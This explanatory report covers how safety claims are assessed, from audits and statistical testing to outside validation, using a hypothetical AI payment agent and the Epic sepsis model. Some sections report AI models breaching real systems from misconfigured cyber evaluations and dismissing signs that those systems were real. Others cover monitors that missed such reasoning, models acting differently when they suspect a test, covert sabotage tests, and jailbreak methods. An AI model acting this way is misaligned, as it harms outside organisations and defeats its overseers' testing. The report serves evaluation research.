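None of these projects tried to prove that a language model makes good decisions. A rule that ordinary code enforces, such as blocking payments above $100 without a record, is a good candidate for proof. Operator's rule about "any significant action" can't be proved in the same way, because it depended on the model's judgement of what was significant, and nobody has formally defined that. A company that wants the strongest evidence for a safeguard therefore has a reason to put it in ordinary code where possible.

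### Examining, interviewing and testing

Assessors inspect most safeguards rather than proving them correct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls, as auditors call safeguards, and a companion guide to assessing them, SP 800-53A. NIST (2022) describes the guide's purpose as verifying that controls are implemented, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. A control can be implemented and still fail the other two conditions. For instance, an active approval step might send its requests to the inbox of someone who has left the company.

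The notes in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* define the guide's three assessment methods. Examining means reviewing or observing things such as specifications, mechanisms and activities. Interviewing means discussing the control with people in the organisation. Testing means exercising the control under specified conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones.

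An assessor of the payment agent could examine the software settings and find the approval step switched on. The finance team might say in an interview that they switch it off at the end of each month, when requests pile up for the hundreds of invoices due. Neither check would show whether the step works, so the assessor could also have the agent try to pay a $150 test invoice and see whether the payment waits for approval.

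Assessors also choose the depth and coverage of each method. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5* summarises the options as basic, focused or comprehensive, with a sample size to suit the assurance needed. A basic examination might mean skimming the approval policy and a few records. A comprehensive one might include the code, its change history and a large set of payments. In either case, the company could say that an assessor had "examined" the control, so the word is of little use unless the depth and coverage are also given.

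The phrase "assessed under SP 800-53A" alone also doesn't establish whether a claim is tested locally or externally validated. In a notice about an earlier draft of the guide, NIST (2021) explained that organisations can use the procedures for both self-assessments and independent third-party assessments.

An inspection that only samples the records leaves most of them unread. Suppose that 12 of the agent's 6,000 payments in half a year went through without a required approval. An assessor who drew 25 payments at random would have about a 95% chance of missing all 12. Sampling is much more likely to catch a safeguard that fails often, or for everyone at once, than one that fails rarely.

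### One date or a whole period

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The assessment always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. There are two types of report, and suppliers don't always say on their websites which type they have.

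| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | One date | A period, often 6 or 12 months |
| What the auditor gives an opinion on | Whether the company's description of its system is accurate, and whether the design of the controls is suitable | The same, plus whether the controls worked throughout the period |
| Results of the auditor's tests of controls | Not included | Included, with any failures found |

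Type 2 reports add what auditors call operating effectiveness. Suppose the payment company's approval step is active on 1 March. On 10 March an engineer switches it off to fix a bug and forgets to switch it back on until 2 April. A Type 1 report dated 1 March would be accurate but would not cover the later gap. An auditor preparing a Type 2 report for January to June might catch the gap, but only by checking the change log or payments from those three weeks.

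Type 1 reports are useful for a company that launched its product last month and has no long record to audit. Such a report is better evidence than a policy because the auditor checks that the description matches a system that exists. It becomes misleading when a customer takes it as evidence about the rest of the year.

Neither type is designed to assess whether an AI model behaves well. The criteria cover matters such as who can access a system and how the company handles changes to it. The controls could include an approval step if the company puts it in the system description. Otherwise, a clean Type 2 report might give the customer plenty of information about the company's passwords and backups but none about unauthorised payments.

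### A test environment with an open connection

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that a safeguard it had been describing to its models was missing. The company uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. In these exercises, the model must retrieve hidden information from another machine in a fictional network. A partner firm, Irregular, provided some of the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

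The sealed environment was only at the defined level, but both companies believed that somebody had implemented it. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two, and neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review. Their agreement was no stronger evidence than one company's belief, because both relied on the same unchecked assumption. An assessor who interviewed staff at both companies in June would probably have been told, sincerely, that the environment was sealed. Trying to load a web page from inside it would have been a better check.

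On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and by 24 July it had identified three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. When Anthropic published its report on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had detected the activity.

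The review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation group investigating the incidents. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

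That makes a fifth serious incident much less likely but doesn't rule one out, because an AI model did most of the reading. Anthropic also tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found they would have missed the incident Anthropic is most concerned about. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. The wide search did catch that incident, so the weakness evidently doesn't affect every AI reviewer equally.

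The July rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, can't be used to estimate how often a model with an open connection would do harm. The search had missed relevant transcripts, and in a properly sealed environment no run could have reached an outside system, however the model behaved.

Anthropic's account of the causes also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had been told that they were offline and had mostly described the real systems as part of the exercise. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims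 about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The basic facts about the environment did not change, since the instructions had wrongly said that there was no connection.

Early incident reports often have this weakness. Anthropic reasonably wanted to tell the public quickly, and a week was enough to establish that the connection was open, but working out why the models acted as they did took longer.

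### Verifying isolation before every evaluation

At the end of August, Anthropic published new practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) requires cyber evaluations to run, by default, in an environment whose only outside connection is to the model. This configuration should be "verified before every evaluation begins". Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and that outside evaluations have resumed under them.

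Checking before every evaluation matters because a single check would have the weakness of a Type 1 report. Repeated checks limit how long an error can go unnoticed, although a setting could still change during a run. The incidents involved runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic also asks evaluators to monitor network activity continuously and end any run that goes out of bounds.

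Another of the practices is that evaluators should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old prompts used the second wording, which presents a specification as a description of what someone has built. If the isolation fails, that description is false and gives the model a reason to treat any real system it encounters as fake, whereas the instruction still makes sense.

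Isolation checks wouldn't have prevented every incident of this kind. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The environment apparently matched its specification, but the specification allowed something that turned out to be dangerous.

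Outsiders have only Anthropic's written commitment to the new rule and its word that people are following it. Dated records of what each check tried and found would be better evidence, and would also show whether the checks ever fail. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations found misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the test environment.

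### Accidental training on written reasoning

A similar failure occurred in Anthropic's training. Claude models write out their reasoning before acting, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. Anthropic tries to avoid training on this text because a model rewarded or penalised for what it writes there might learn to hide its actual reasoning. In 2026, the company found that a fraction of its training runs had trained on it anyway. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

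The error also matters for the four incidents, because written reasoning was Anthropic's main evidence of why its models acted as they did. If training taught a model to write reasoning that looks good, that reasoning would be less reliable evidence. Anthropic doesn't report that this happened to the models in the incidents, and it already treats written reasoning as an imperfect guide.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the software. Environments and the rewards they give must now conform to an agreed specification, and new technical measures reduce the risk of accidental training on reasoning. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults including misconfigurations, broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

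Anthropic used automated monitors to find faulty environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each warning. By the spring, problems were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

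## Tests run by the developer: what a pass supports

An inspection can show that the payment agent's approval step is active. To learn whether the step works, the company has to try to get payments past it. In the example, it made 2,000 attempts in March and none succeeded. Suppose it continues to 3,000 attempts and still none succeed. The claim is then at the tested-locally level. The tests support a weaker conclusion than that the step never fails, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

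### What 3,000 clean attempts rule out

Let p be the chance that any one attempt gets past the step, and assume for now that the attempts are independent, so that one result carries no information about the next. The chance that one attempt fails to get through is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a run of 3,000 clean attempts would be practically impossible. If p were one in a million, it would be almost certain. Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

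> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all n independent test attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 attempts and no failures, the limit is about 0.1%.

A failure rate of 0.1% would still let about 1,000 payments through in a million attempts. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 attempts are too few to show it. The company would need about three million attempts without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

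The limit means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a run this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.1%. An engineer could reasonably be more confident than that after reading the code and finding it simple, or less confident if the last three versions failed.

By the same formula, the limit is about 0.6% for the independent laboratory's 500 clean attempts in April, compared with 0.15% for the company's own 2,000. The laboratory's result is at a higher maturity level but rules out less, so readers need the number of attempts as well as the level.

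### Thirty versions of the same invoice

In practice, tests are rarely independent of each other. Someone writes a scenario, such as an urgent invoice that appears to come from the boss, and then varies the supplier, the amount and the wording. If the agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle most of the others, so passing them all is weaker evidence than passing the same number of independent tests.

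Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 3,000 attempts were 100 scenarios with 30 variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. Dividing 3,000 by 15.5 gives an effective sample of about 194 independent attempts, which raises the upper limit to about 1.5%.

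| Correlation within scenarios | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

These limits are approximations. The design effect describes how correlation increases the variance of an average, and applying it to a run with no failures is a shortcut. The company also can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every result is the same. It has to guess ρ from earlier versions that did fail, or from similar products.

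Adding variants hardly increases the effective sample. With 300 variants per scenario instead of 30, the company would make 30,000 attempts, but at a correlation of 0.5 the effective sample would rise only from 194 to 199. If it spread the same 30,000 attempts over 1,000 scenarios with 30 variants each, the effective sample would be about 1,935. The number of scenarios therefore matters more than the total number of attempts, and a company that publishes only the total leaves it out.

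### Why testing alone can't show ultra-high reliability

For some systems, even one failure in a million attempts would be far too many. Civil aircraft regulators, for example, have asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what an observer could conclude from testing software that never failed. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

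> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When the further running time t equals the failure-free time already observed, t₀, the probability of no failure during t is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before the program had an even chance of running a billion more without failing.

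An observer who already trusts the software needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from that trust. In one example, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the software has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at almost 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

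Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, which leaves those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

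They considered several ways to supplement testing:

- **Past products.** A good record with similar software helps, but eight successes out of eight would justify only about 90% confidence in the ninth, if the observer began with no view.
- **Proofs.** These help, but only as far as the formal description they cover matches reality.
- **Simple designs and small changes.** Both make a system easier to analyse, and a small change to a trusted design leaves less room for new faults.
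- **Separate safety mechanisms.** With a second, independent safeguard, no single piece of software has to be ultra-reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

Combining these sources justifies more confidence, but in their view not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

The payment company could most easily add a separate mechanism, such as having its bank reject any payment above $100 that lacks an approval code. If each safeguard missed 0.1% of unapproved payments and their failures were independent, only one unapproved payment in a million would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

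Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought the basic message was right, but they objected to people citing them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to the software that runs the tests and to the "oracle" that decides whether each result is correct. The payment company might run three million simulated payments in a weekend, but if its oracle checks only that an approval request appeared, it will miss a payment that went out before the request was answered.

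### From the test environment to customers' accounts

Even a correct limit applies only under the test conditions. To apply it to customers' payments, the company must assume that customers run the version it tested and that the tests resemble their payments. It must also assume that the test counts the right thing, that nobody is searching for a way past the step, and that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

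The version is the easiest thing for the company to check, because it can record what it tested and compare that with what it shipped. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require researchers who publish a safety claim to state any uncertainty that comes from differences between saved versions of the model, later changes to the deployed system, or differences between test conditions and real use.

That last gap is harder to measure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour afterwards. In one study it cites, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories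 or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Medicine has older examples, including a sepsis model that was much less accurate when outsiders tested it on new patients.

The payment company could narrow the gap by basing its scenarios on real invoices, with the customers' permission. But it would still have no invoices from industries it hasn't sold to yet.

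### What an attack success rate counts

Developers often test a model's resistance to misuse by attacking it, then publish the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack made the model comply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

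One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, against 31% for an older attack. The new attack got 392 tries at each request, eight under each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words. A scoring program then chose the most promising reply. The older attack got one try. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

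Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a high-randomness setting and no special attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks had reached 88% on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the best attack's success could apparently have come from repeated attempts.

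A success rate for a single attempt is closer to what happens when an ordinary user makes one careless request, while a rate for many attempts better reflects a fraudster who can send the payment agent hundreds of invoices and needs only one to work. The two kinds of rate aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, for example, is an estimate for 15 attempts, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts the success of similar attacks within 10, so the 8.5% can't simply be added to that chart.

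The judge that decides which replies are harmful, often another AI model, can also distort a comparison. Suppose that attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and that the judge is right about 80% of replies from both. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rates could still be 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge makes different kinds of errors:

| | System A | System B |
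|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies that it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily. Other researchers found a similar problem in practice. Two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

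Some test prompts do not clearly ask for anything a model should refuse. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten prompts about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. An attack success rate above 80% in that category is therefore weak evidence of how often the models broke the policy.

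### Attackers who learn

The 0.1% limit applies only if attempts are random draws from the same pool, but an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures. Suppose one invoice wording in 10,000 gets past the approval step. A set of 3,000 random tests would probably miss it. A fraudster who finds it will use it on every later invoice, and the failure rate on those invoices will be close to 100%.

People keep finding ways around the safeguards of leading AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, members of the public submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models to one project, and researchers have got past some safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Developers train models to resist known attacks, but attackers keep finding new ones. The reported success rate of prompt injection fell for major models released between May 2024 and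 August 2025, but it remained relatively high.

A good score against known attacks is still useful because it means that easy, familiar attacks are less likely to work. But it becomes less useful as attackers learn, even if the developer changes nothing.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave differently because someone is testing it, which ordinary software doesn't do unless someone programmed it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, among the reasons reliable testing before release has become harder.

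In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413) or from real use (333). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same scale as the c-statistic, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models would notice without prompting, assuming the models answered honestly. They didn't measure whether models act on what they notice.

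Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 openly available models, of which 24 could detect tests better than chance. When requests were presented as hypothetical, flat refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. On a standard set of harmful requests, 21 of 140 changes in framing had a statistically significant effect, with compliance rising by as much as 30 points. A model's ability to detect a test did not predict how much its behaviour changed, so a single awareness score would be a poor guide to how far to trust a test.

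*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, or obviously dangerous tasks may make it both more suspicious and more careful. The researchers found no systematic effect of these mentions on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, where refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, and then carried out the hazardous instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who also found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

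Researchers can get better evidence of cause and effect by changing a model's internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed activity associated with test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from operators and to help with misuse, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other behaviour changed little. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which some changes made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

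These results suggest that the tests made the models look somewhat safer than they are. As a less worrying explanation, Anthropic suggested that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model may behave worse when it treats nothing as real. Claude did so in the 2026 incidents, when it mistook companies' live systems for part of an exercise.

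*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Declining was probably more useful to readers than issuing a reassuring score would have been.

How much this matters for the payment agent depends on whether the safeguard is in ordinary code or in the model. If code blocks payments above $100, the block works the same way whether or not the model detects a test, although the model might still avoid it by splitting a large payment. If the model decides when to ask for approval, the 3,000 test results apply to real use only if it behaves the same way with real money.

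### What developers are best placed to do

Despite these weaknesses, developers have advantages as testers that outsiders rarely match. They know what data they trained a model on and what went wrong during training, much of which never becomes public. They can also examine the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with several experimental interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders who can only send messages to a closed model can't run experiments like the one that suppressed test awareness, so some of the best evidence about whether a developer's tests are trustworthy has to come from the developer.

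Test results can also support useful but limited conclusions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, warned that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the tested setting. But he thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

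A failed test is easier to interpret than a pass. A single unapproved $150 payment disproves the claim that the agent "cannot" make such payments, with no need to calculate a confidence limit. The developer can also repair the fault before customers encounter it, which an outside tester usually can't do.

However, the repair creates a new version. If the payment company finds a failure on attempt 2,400 and changes the code, the 2,399 clean attempts before it tested software that customers will no longer use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is another long run without failures. Repeating the same scenarios would be weaker evidence than the first run, because the engineers now know what is in them. The company would do better to withhold some scenarios from the engineers and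 use them only after the repair.

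## Independent re-testing and review of safety claims

"External validation" can mean that outsiders repeat the developer's test, test the system in a new setting, or review the developer's argument and evidence without testing anything. Any of these can raise a claim to the fourth maturity level, but each catches a different kind of mistake. The table shows how each might go badly for the payment company.

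| Activity | Example of a bad result | What the result overturns | What the activity could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | A laboratory reruns the company's 2,000 attempts from March, and 40 payments go through without approval | The company's account of its own test | Kinds of payment that the test never included |
| Testing in a new setting | A British hospital tries the agent, which pays £95 without approval although that is more than $100 | The assumption that the March result applies to this customer | Problems that only other customers have |
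| Reviewing the argument and evidence | An auditor reads the test report and notices that every attempt used the same supplier | The step from the test result to the conclusion | Facts that nobody wrote down or handed over |

A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, the auditor's objection about the single supplier would be just as strong if the laboratory's rerun had produced no failures.

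### Repeating the developer's test

An independent laboratory that repeats a company's test can expose a coding error, a miscount, a lucky run or selective reporting. If the laboratory reuses the company's scripts, however, it will probably repeat any bugs in them. Writing new scripts from the company's description takes longer but is more likely to reveal those bugs.

Rerunning the same attempts also adds little statistical evidence. After 2,000 independent attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.15%. Another 2,000 independent attempts without a failure would lower it to 0.075%, but rerunning the same 2,000 invoices would leave it at about 0.15% because ordinary code does the same thing each time it gets the same input.

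Outsiders often can't repeat AI developers' safety tests. None of the 13 developers in the 2025 transparency index had published the code and prompts needed to repeat its safeguard evaluations. Google DeepMind did release its tests of whether models could deceive their overseers, which is more than most developers do.

Published results can contain errors. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. The correction made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected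 problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. The curve plots the share of sepsis patients who would trigger an alert against the share of other patients who would, at every possible alert threshold. A useless model flags both groups equally often, which gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect one gives an area of 1. The AUC, also called the c-statistic, is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it.

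*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's scores for 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63.

At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts would be most useful for patients whom doctors were not already treating promptly, but the model identified just 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

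University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, as saying that Epic wasn't wrong but had used a different definition. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Their study therefore showed that Epic's figure did not describe how well the model would warn doctors about sepsis they hadn't noticed.

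A later study at the same hospitals shows how much the timing matters. It covered about 77,000 adults, and University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) gives three results for the same model:

| Predictions counted | Chance that a patient with sepsis got the higher score |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the hospital stay | 87% |
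| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Counting every prediction would have made the model look even better than Epic had reported, but its predictions before the blood culture were barely better than chance. The researchers suspect that its predictions partly reflected doctors' own suspicions, through the tests and treatments they had ordered. A payment safeguard that worked only on invoices a clerk had already marked as suspicious would have the same flaw. It would do well in a test on old invoices that included the clerk's marks, but it couldn't warn the owner before the clerk noticed anything.

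Michigan's result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original sepsis model. Across 11 sets of results, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range, with a pooled value of 0.65. Outside tests sometimes nearly match the developer's figure, however. For another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, the pooled AUC in the same review was 0.79, compared with 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

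Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time an outside test produced mostly similar results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model first.

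| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and its AUC fell only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But a hospital couldn't safely copy another's threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were less reliable than Oregon's, partly because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

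The first version reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of these four sites, higher than any result that Patel and colleagues had pooled. A single external study could therefore have made this version look useless or rather good, depending on the hospital and the method.

The way predictions are counted can affect a model's measured performance as much as the choice of hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The study first gave each stay a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. Scored this way, the model had an AUC of 0.86.

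They then checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. For the same patients, the average AUC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to avoid overwhelming staff, the AUC fell to 0.53.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient inflates the result, because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently and ignores many false alerts. They concede that counting by prediction also has problems, because the result depends on the chosen time window. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in the four health systems that had adjusted the model, to between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window.

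A nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert needs the per-prediction figures, while a hospital choosing which patients to put on a watch list might reasonably use the per-patient ones. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model as of August 2025. Neither figure for the second version applies to them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

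The evaluation group METR has reviewed three documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and a second review from March 2026 concern sabotage, in which a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concerns the risk that a model could automate research and development.

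| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models |
| Non-public materials METR saw | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist and follow-up questions, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups with staff, some monitoring results, material from the March review |
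| Main dispute | Whether a model could hide bad goals without writing about them | Whether Anthropic's tests would reveal bad goals, and how capable the model was | Whether a staff survey could rule out dangerous capabilities |
| METR's view of the risk | Very low | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| METR's view of the evidence | Strong enough overall | Several supporting claims weak without more work | Inadequate |

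METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews but became less satisfied with the evidence. A headline such as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be accurate for every review but would not show that change.

METR's most valuable contribution in October may have been to ask whether Anthropic had penalised Opus 4 for misaligned thoughts in its written reasoning. That it hadn't was on a list of assumptions METR had asked Anthropic to confirm. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had read only the original report would have had little reason to doubt Anthropic's first answer.

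METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, but by publication it had interviewed only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. Anthropic addressed many of METR's other objections before publishing. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9.

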